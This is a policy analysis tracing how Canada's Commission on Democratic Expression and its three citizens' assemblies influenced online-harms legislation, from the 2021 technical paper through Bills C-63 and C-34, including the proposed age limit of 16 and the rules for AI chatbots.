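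The commissioners cite a more precise bill, then before the US Congress, that would have removed a platform's immunity if the platform knowingly or recklessly used personal data to recommend content that materially contributed to physical or severe emotional injury. The commissioners themselves do not specify what state of mind or type of injury a claimant would have to prove. Without those limits, cautious companies might have stopped recommending lawful posts on any controversial subject, which is the over-removal the commissioners wanted to avoid.

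### Why not simply ban disinformation?

In a note on free expression in the 2022 report, McLachlin explains that section 2(b) of the Charter protects misinformation, along with most other harmful speech except violence and threats of violence. To restrict such speech under section 1, a government must show that it has a pressing objective, that the limit is no broader than necessary and that its effects are proportionate.

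Canada's old law against false news failed this test. Section 181 of the Criminal Code made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to wilfully publish news that the publisher knew was false and that was likely to cause "injury or mischief to a public interest". Ernst Zundel challenged his conviction for publishing a pamphlet that denied the Holocaust, and McLachlin's 1992 majority judgment struck the section down. Her note describes the prohibition as vague and overbroad. Parliament formally repealed it in 2019.

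The old offence already required the publisher to know that the news was false, so limiting a new ban to deliberate lies would not be enough to save it. The ban would also have to define the harm precisely enough for people to know what they may say. A law against lying about where to vote might meet that standard, but one against undermining trust in institutions probably would not.

McLachlin's note also raises a problem for the commission's plan. She says Parliament must define any restrictions on speech very precisely and cannot leave the decision to unelected officials. Jaffer had made a similar objection in 2021. McLachlin suggests starting with speech that is already illegal and expanding the system over the years. She warns that the scheme could "implode in an agony of court challenges" if Parliament tried to do too much too fast.

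This helps explain why the commissioners chose a Code of Practice on Disinformation. Government and the major platforms would have worked out commitments together, including:

- cutting off advertising revenue from problem content;
- making political and issue advertising more transparent;
- giving users more control over what they see;
- sharing data with fact-checkers and researchers.

The commissioners call this soft law, and they valued it because the parties could agree on it cheaply and revise it often.

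### What happened to the European model?

The proposal was based on a code that Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed in the European Union in 2018. Anderson and colleagues call it a valuable instrument and say every signatory had improved on all five commitments. But their evidence is a comparison of the companies' own reports over time. Elsewhere the commissioners complain that platforms' reports on content are often incomplete and that nobody can verify them. Some of the improvement may have been only in the reporting. In its own assessment in September 2020, the European Commission praised the code in similar terms but also found shortcomings, which it blamed mainly on self-regulation.

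Later events support the criticism. The EU published a stronger code in June 2022, but because it was voluntary, Twitter was able to withdraw in May 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company.

On July 1, 2025, the EU code became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms. Signing remains voluntary, but independent auditors check whether the largest signatories keep their commitments. The act separately requires all very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. The commissioners had also planned a binding duty and a regulator alongside their code, so their plan as a whole was closer to this arrangement than to the 2018 code they praised.

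European rules that took effect on October 29, 2025, also let approved researchers apply for platforms' internal data through national regulators. Applicants must belong to a research organization, so the Canadian commission's second tier would have been more generous to journalists. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data and for failures in its advertising archive. By the start of 2026, Europe had put two of the Canadian commission's main ideas into practice, but researchers could not apply for internal data until three years after the EU adopted the law, and at least one large platform had resisted the obligations on public data and advertising.

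### The second Citizens' Assembly

The second assembly was more willing than the first to use criminal law. PPF asked the assembly's 42 members whether people and organizations that knowingly spread disinformation to cause harm should face legal penalties or other consequences. The members met online and in Ottawa in October and November 2021, heard from 13 speakers and unanimously endorsed 27 recommendations, according to PPF's January 2022 report.

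The assembly wanted Parliament to allow the prosecution of people who conspire to create disinformation campaigns that significantly harm the public interest. The offence that the Supreme Court had struck down also used the term "public interest", but the members asked Parliament to define such campaigns, and a good definition might have helped the new law survive in court. Their proposals on elections had a better chance. One would have restored the word "knowingly" to a ban on certain false statements about candidates, such as claims about their citizenship or criminal record. Another would have targeted organized attempts to undermine an election while protecting jokes, parody and good-faith statements.

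Other recommendations would have:

- created a regulator with an online court for complaints;
- made platforms disclose what they take down, to discourage excessive removals;
- required users' informed consent before a platform shows them content chosen by an algorithm;
- set up a national centre to teach people to recognize disinformation;
- appointed a special envoy to work with platforms and foreign governments.

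The assembly also wanted the regulator to identify sources of harmful disinformation and make platforms label them. The commissioners did not recommend this power, which would have had a public body officially judge who spreads falsehoods. They cited the assembly's work repeatedly in their report but proposed no new criminal offence.

Five members wrote minority reports, most of which expressed thanks or urged action. James Davies disagreed with the wording on conspiracy because it would let someone acting alone run a damaging campaign and escape prosecution. He thought the requirement of significant harm would already exclude minor cases. Dawn Sugimoto suggested making platforms use their targeting systems to show people free public service messages about disinformation.

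### The third assembly and the missing third report

The third assembly, unlike the first two, was held at the request of the heritage minister, who wanted help rethinking his department's approach to online harms after a 2021 proposal drew heavy criticism. Its members reviewed the advice of a government-appointed expert group, along with the earlier work of the commission and the assemblies.

According to Public Policy Forum's *Citizens' Assembly on Democratic Expression* (2022), 39 of the 45 members had served in one of the first two assemblies, and the other six had volunteered before but had not been selected. The assembly again reached unanimity, this time on 43 recommendations, but most members had already endorsed a regulator. Five commissioners, including McLachlin and Owen, were among the 18 guest presenters. The result is better evidence of how informed participants refined their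 views than of what a new group of Canadians would have decided.

The first assembly had declared that anonymity was not a right, but the third recommended no law on how platforms handle it and instead proposed a voluntary system for verifying identity. The third assembly also did not repeat the second's call for a new disinformation offence. Its members treated disinformation as "lawful but awful" and preferred preventive measures such as research, education and limits on automated accounts.

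The assembly was tougher on other content and on companies. Platforms would have had 24 hours after a complaint to remove child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Hate speech, incitement and terrorist content would have gone through a slower system that prioritized cases by potential harm and reach. The assembly also wanted to end targeted advertising and content for people under 16, and asked the government to consider making company directors personally liable. As a last resort, the regulator could have cut off a service with extensive criminal activity. An ombudsperson would have collected complaints, and whistleblowers could have gone to the regulator, which filled a gap in the commissioners' plan.

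The report includes four minority statements, one of them a poem about switching off a computer. Melanie Watson wanted more support for Canadian content and rules against electronic waste. Fauzia Bajwa, a former software developer, warned that large technology companies could capture the regulator, and called for antitrust measures to reduce their power. Her warning also applies to the commission's own plan, which gave platforms seats on the advisory bodies but left competition policy to the Competition Bureau.

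The commission seems never to have issued a third report. The original plan, according to the Public Policy Forum (PPF) project page, was to publish recommendations every year for three years. The third assembly's report describes the initiative as "intended to be three years long" but lists only two periods in which the commission convened, 2020–21 and 2021–22. PPF called the assembly's report of September 2022 the final one. PPF's *DemX* page doesn't list a third commission report, but this is weak evidence because it also omits the 2022 report. The likeliest explanation is that the minister's request replaced the third year's work. Canadian Heritage, which was already paying for much of the project, appointed its own experts in early 2022 and then asked for an assembly to respond to them.

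## How much of the commission's plan reached Canadian law?

By early December 2026, Parliament had enacted none of the commission's main proposals. The government's first attempt, in 2021, relied on fast takedowns, contrary to the commission's approach. Bill C-63 of 2024 adopted a duty to act responsibly but lapsed within a year. Its successor, Bill C-34, contains the same duty and was before a House of Commons committee in early December 2026.

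### The 2021 paper

On July 29, 2021, six months after the commission's first report, the government released its own plan in a technical paper for public comment. The paper covered terrorist content, incitement to violence, hate speech, intimate images shared without consent and child sexual exploitation. Once a user flagged a post, the platform would have had 24 hours to decide whether it fell into one of these categories and, if it did, to block access to it in Canada. Platforms would also have had to look for such content themselves, with automated systems if necessary.

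This was the takedown approach the commissioners had rejected, backed by fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue or $25 million, whichever was higher. The duty to search increased the risk of over-removal, because a company that must find hate speech among millions of posts will use software that is bad at judging context.

The paper proposed a regulator, a recourse council for disputes over individual posts and an advisory board. All three had counterparts in the commission's plan, but the paper's versions would have served a system for removing posts. The paper improved on the commission's work in one respect, by naming the content that the law would cover and basing the list on existing offences. This went some way towards providing the definition Jaffer had found missing.

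Civil liberties groups and academics criticized the plan. Global Partners Digital (2021), a human rights organization, wanted the government to consider users' freedom of expression and privacy before it extended the rules to more services. In February 2022 the government published a summary of the responses and conceded that most were critical.

### The expert group and Bill C-63

Canadian Heritage appointed 12 experts in March 2022 to help it start again. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, and Pierre Trudel of the Université de Montréal co-chaired the group. Two members, Taylor Owen and Vivek Krishnamurthy, belonged to the commission's second panel. A third, Heidi Tworek, had advised the commission, and a fourth, Bernie Farber, chaired the Canadian Anti-Hate Network, which had sent the commission a written submission. The experts disagreed about a lot, but they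 generally favoured requiring platforms to assess and reduce risks over policing individual posts.

Bill C-63, which the government introduced in February 2024, followed that approach. Its first part, the Online Harms Act, would have imposed a duty to act responsibly on large social media services and created a Digital Safety Commission to enforce it. The duty covered seven kinds of harmful content. The bill kept the 24-hour deadline for two of them, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Fines could have reached 8 percent of global revenue.

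The bill also contained much that the commission had not asked for, including a hate crime offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment and the return of section 13 of the Canadian Human Rights Act. The result was close to the partisan fight the commissioners had feared. Critics concentrated on the speech offences, and the less controversial rules for platforms stalled too. In December 2024 the justice minister offered to split the bill, but little time remained. C-63 died when the prorogation of Parliament ended the session in January 2025, according to Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026), a ministerial briefing.

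### What Bill C-34 would require

Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. It would create two laws: the Digital Safety Act, which contains the rules, and the Digital Safety Commission of Canada Act, which sets up the regulator. Blakes' *Canada's Digital Safety Act*, a law firm's summary, notes that the bill keeps C-63's seven categories:

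- intimate images and similar material shared without consent;
- child sexual abuse material;
- posts that push children towards self-harm;
- bullying of children;
- speech that foments hatred;
- incitement to violence;
- terrorist or violent extremist material.

The list is much shorter than the commission's. Disinformation is missing, and so is the harassment of adults unless it fits another category.

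Under the duty to act responsibly, a social media service would have to take "adequate" measures to reduce the risk that users see harmful content. It could choose which measures to take, such as limiting how widely people can share a post. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* justifies the duty in much the same way as the commissioners did, arguing that companies design the algorithms that amplify harmful content and should answer for the risks. Services would also have to label some AI-generated material and let users block each other and report posts. The commission wanted platforms to label all bots by default, whereas C-34 would require labels on harmful content when the company has reason to believe that bots amplified it.

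A second duty, to protect children, would require every regulated service to include design features that the regulator would specify later. The third would require social media services to block access to the two worst categories of material within 24 hours of finding it or receiving a report of it. The person who posted the material would have a chance to respond.

Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), another law firm's guide, describes the digital safety plans that services would have to publish. A social media company would disclose how much harmful content it had moderated, how quickly it had acted, what resources it had assigned to compliance and how well its protections for children worked. These plans resemble the risk reports the commission proposed in 2021, but the commissioners also wanted companies to address wider risks, such as those to elections and public health.

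C-34 also covers AI chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, the service would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person was available. Companies would also have to reduce the risk of a chatbot posing as a human or a licensed professional, or manipulating users into an emotional attachment that cuts them off from other people. The commission did not address these chatbots. It finished its second report months before ChatGPT appeared, and the duty it proposed applied to companies that spread material made by other people.

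Cabinet could later add other types of online service that pose a significant risk to children. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, warns in *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026) that this could extend the bill to cloud storage, gaming and message boards. Elsewhere, the bill is narrower than the commission's plan. It exempts private messaging features, while the commissioners wanted to cover large messaging groups, and it leaves out sites whose main purpose is to provide search results.

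### The regulator's powers

The Digital Safety Commission could summon witnesses, order companies to produce records, hold hearings and, with a warrant, enter premises. It could order a company to comply, and the Federal Court could enforce the order. It would also issue guidelines and codes of conduct, like the regulator that the Commission on Democratic Expression proposed.

A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to 3 percent of its group's global revenue or $10 million, whichever was higher. For offences such as defying an order, fines could reach 5 percent or $20 million. Both percentages are well below those in C-63. A company that had taken proper care would have a defence, as the commissioners had wanted for the duty they proposed.

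The regulator could accredit people whose primary purpose is research or education, show them an inventory of a platform's data and order the platform to give them access. This is one of the commission's better ideas. The commissioners had wanted journalists to qualify, but a newspaper would have trouble meeting the primary-purpose test.

The bill offers less to an individual. The bullying category would not protect the pharmacist in the earlier example, because she is an adult. If the insult to her religion was severe enough to foment hatred, the platform would have to reduce the risk that people see such posts, but it would not have to delete this one. She could report it to the regulator but could not get a removal order, because that remedy covers only intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Even a credible threat to her life would not trigger the 24-hour rule, although this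 was the one case in which the commissioners wanted their regulator to order fast removal. Osler's list of remedies includes no right to sue the platform, so on lawsuits C-34 is closer to the commission's first report than to its second.

| The commission's proposal | 2021 technical paper | Bill C-63 (2024) | Bill C-34 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to act responsibly | No; a duty to find and block five kinds of content | Yes, for seven kinds of content | Yes, for the same seven, with a version for chatbots |
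| Regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Social Media Council | An advisory board | No; an ombudsperson for users | None in the official summaries |
| E-tribunal | A recourse council for the five kinds of content | No; the regulator hears complaints about two kinds | As in C-63 |
| Notice and notice | No | No | No, though services have duties to notify users whose posts others report |
| 24-hour removal, only for credible and imminent threats | For all five kinds of content | For child sexual abuse material and intimate images | As in C-63 |
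| Data access for researchers | No | Yes, with accreditation | Yes, with accreditation |
| Code on disinformation | No | No | No |

The two bills included the parts of the plan that deal with companies but left out those that would have settled disputes between users. Leaving out the e-tribunal was probably wise, because nobody had estimated its caseload. It is harder to explain why the bills left out notice and notice, which would have cost little and required no one to judge the post.

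### The age rule

The most disputed part of C-34, a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, has no basis in the commission's work. Services that the government designates would have to enforce the limit, though the regulator could exempt a service with adequate safeguards for children. In 2022 the commissioners asked for stricter rules on services that minors use, but not for a minimum age. The more obvious model is Australia, which began enforcing a limit of 16 in December 2025.

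Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the House of Commons heritage committee on December 1 that the ban was unlikely to work. In his testimony, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), he cited early evidence that many children get around Australia's ban and Britain's age checks. A face scan cannot reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, so many young adults would have to show identity documents. He noted that France's Constitutional Council had struck down the core of a similar law in August, partly because it gave parents no say.

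The ban could also begin before the regulator can grant exemptions. During the House debate, which Geist describes in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), the Conservative MP Jacob Mantle cited government estimates that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to get started. Millions of Canadians might therefore have to prove their age to use a service that later receives an exemption.

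Geist would remove the ban, write safety standards into the law and restrict young people's access only on platforms that fail to meet them. Laidlaw proposed a smaller change, delaying the ban until the regulator can review the safety plans, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Her amendment would solve the timing problem without rewriting the bill, and it seems the government would lose only an early announcement by accepting it.

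### Fifty decisions for later

Geist supports the duty to act responsibly and calls the bill a strong foundation. His broader objection is that it defers 50 key decisions, by his count, leaving 19 to cabinet and 31 to a regulator that does not yet exist. The bill does not specify which platforms it covers, which of them must enforce the age limit, what they must do about harmful content or what would qualify them for an exemption.

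The government replies that technology changes quickly and the regulator will have the expertise to keep up. A July briefing, also titled *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), argues that regulations would let the regulator adjust companies' obligations as new risks emerge. In the House, one government MP claimed that settling everything in advance would take a 1,500-page bill. When the Conservative critic Rachael Thomas asked Miller what a platform would have to do to earn an exemption, he answered that the bar would be "quite high" and that a regulator should write the guidelines. Geist reports in *Regulator First, Rules Later* (2026) that Miller also acknowledged the committee might set the criteria itself.

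The commissioners had defended their own vague duty in almost the same words, and Jaffer had objected much as Geist does. But less remains undefined now, because Parliament would at least decide which seven kinds of content count as harmful, the part Jaffer most wanted settled. Who must comply and how is still open. Leaving the technical standards for age checks to a regulator is sensible, since they will be out of date in a few years. That reason does not apply to the exemption, which determines whether a 15-year-old may have an account, and MPs could write the basic test for it now.

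Laidlaw also wanted the bill to require safety plans to cover addictive design, recommender systems, content moderation and interactive safeguards. The commission's diagnosis was that ranking systems spread harm, but C-34 leaves it to the regulator to require companies to address those systems.

Supporters put more weight on getting a law at all. The briefing note for Miller includes praise from the Canadian Medical Association, Children First Canada and UNICEF Canada. Children First Canada said the bill "shifts the burden to where it belongs". UNICEF Canada called it a "thoughtful first step" and wanted a duty to consult young people. A minister's staff will tend to choose favourable quotations, but these groups do want the bill. Griffin (2026), in *‘Waiting too long’*, reported that young Canadians were among those asking the government to strengthen it.

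Hate speech divides the parties most. The Conservatives want C-34 to adopt the criminal law's standard of "intense and extreme" hatred, but the bill uses a civil standard, which covers content that foments detestation or vilification. The government can fairly answer that the bill sends nobody to jail and does not require platforms to remove hate speech. Owen, who testified in favour of regulating amplification, asked Conservative MPs, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?" His question does not settle their concern, because a company that faces a fine of 3 percent of its revenue may delete doubtful posts anyway. The commissioners had criticized the same incentive in Germany's law.

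Collins (2026) reported in *MPs eager to move forward on C-34* that Conservative and Bloc Québécois MPs wanted more transparency about the new regulator. In *OpenMedia to CHPC*, Schuler describes OpenMedia's request that the committee make the regulator more independent.

Second-reading debate began on October 21, and the committee began hearings in mid-November. By December 5, the committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year. Miller told reporters that he was open to "reasonable" changes, according to *Government open to amending digital safety bill* (Karadeglija, 2026). The Liberals have a majority, so in the House he can largely decide which changes are reasonable. The bill would then need to pass the Senate.

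### Did the commission influence the bills?

The official accounts of C-34's origins do not name the commission. The main public summary, the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, credits expert workshops, roundtables and "Citizens' Assemblies focused on democratic expression and protecting youth online", among other consultations. The briefing note for Miller credits similar consultations. The Public Policy Forum convened the assemblies on democratic expression, so its wider project does receive credit, although the government had requested the third assembly.

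The third assembly also has a better claim than the commissioners to the 24-hour deadline, because C-63 and C-34 apply it to the same two categories that the assembly had chosen. But the assembly may have taken the idea from the expert group, whose advice its members had studied before they voted.

The best evidence of the commission's influence is the name of the duty. The commission proposed a "duty to act responsibly" in January 2021, when Britain was using the term "duty of care", and both Canadian bills use the commission's phrase. The phrase is ordinary enough that this could be a coincidence, but the department that funded the commission and later appointed two of its members as advisers had certainly seen it. The government reconvened its expert group from March to May 2026, just before it introduced C-34, so the group's members still had a chance to influence that bill.

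The idea behind the name predates the commission. Global Partners Digital's *Online Harms White Paper Consultation* (2019) responded to a British plan for "a statutory duty of care enforced by a regulatory body" nine months before the commission began work, and the commissioners themselves cited Britain's approach. The rules on data access also look more European than Canadian, since the EU likewise gives access only to researchers. In 2021, Canadian Heritage proposed a takedown law even though it had the commission's arguments against such laws. It changed course only after the public criticism, which would probably have forced the change even without the commission.

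The commission therefore probably did more to shape the second attempt than to start it. By the time the government needed a replacement for its 2021 plan, the commission had supplied a Canadian version of the British model, and some of the people who had worked on it took part in the discussions.
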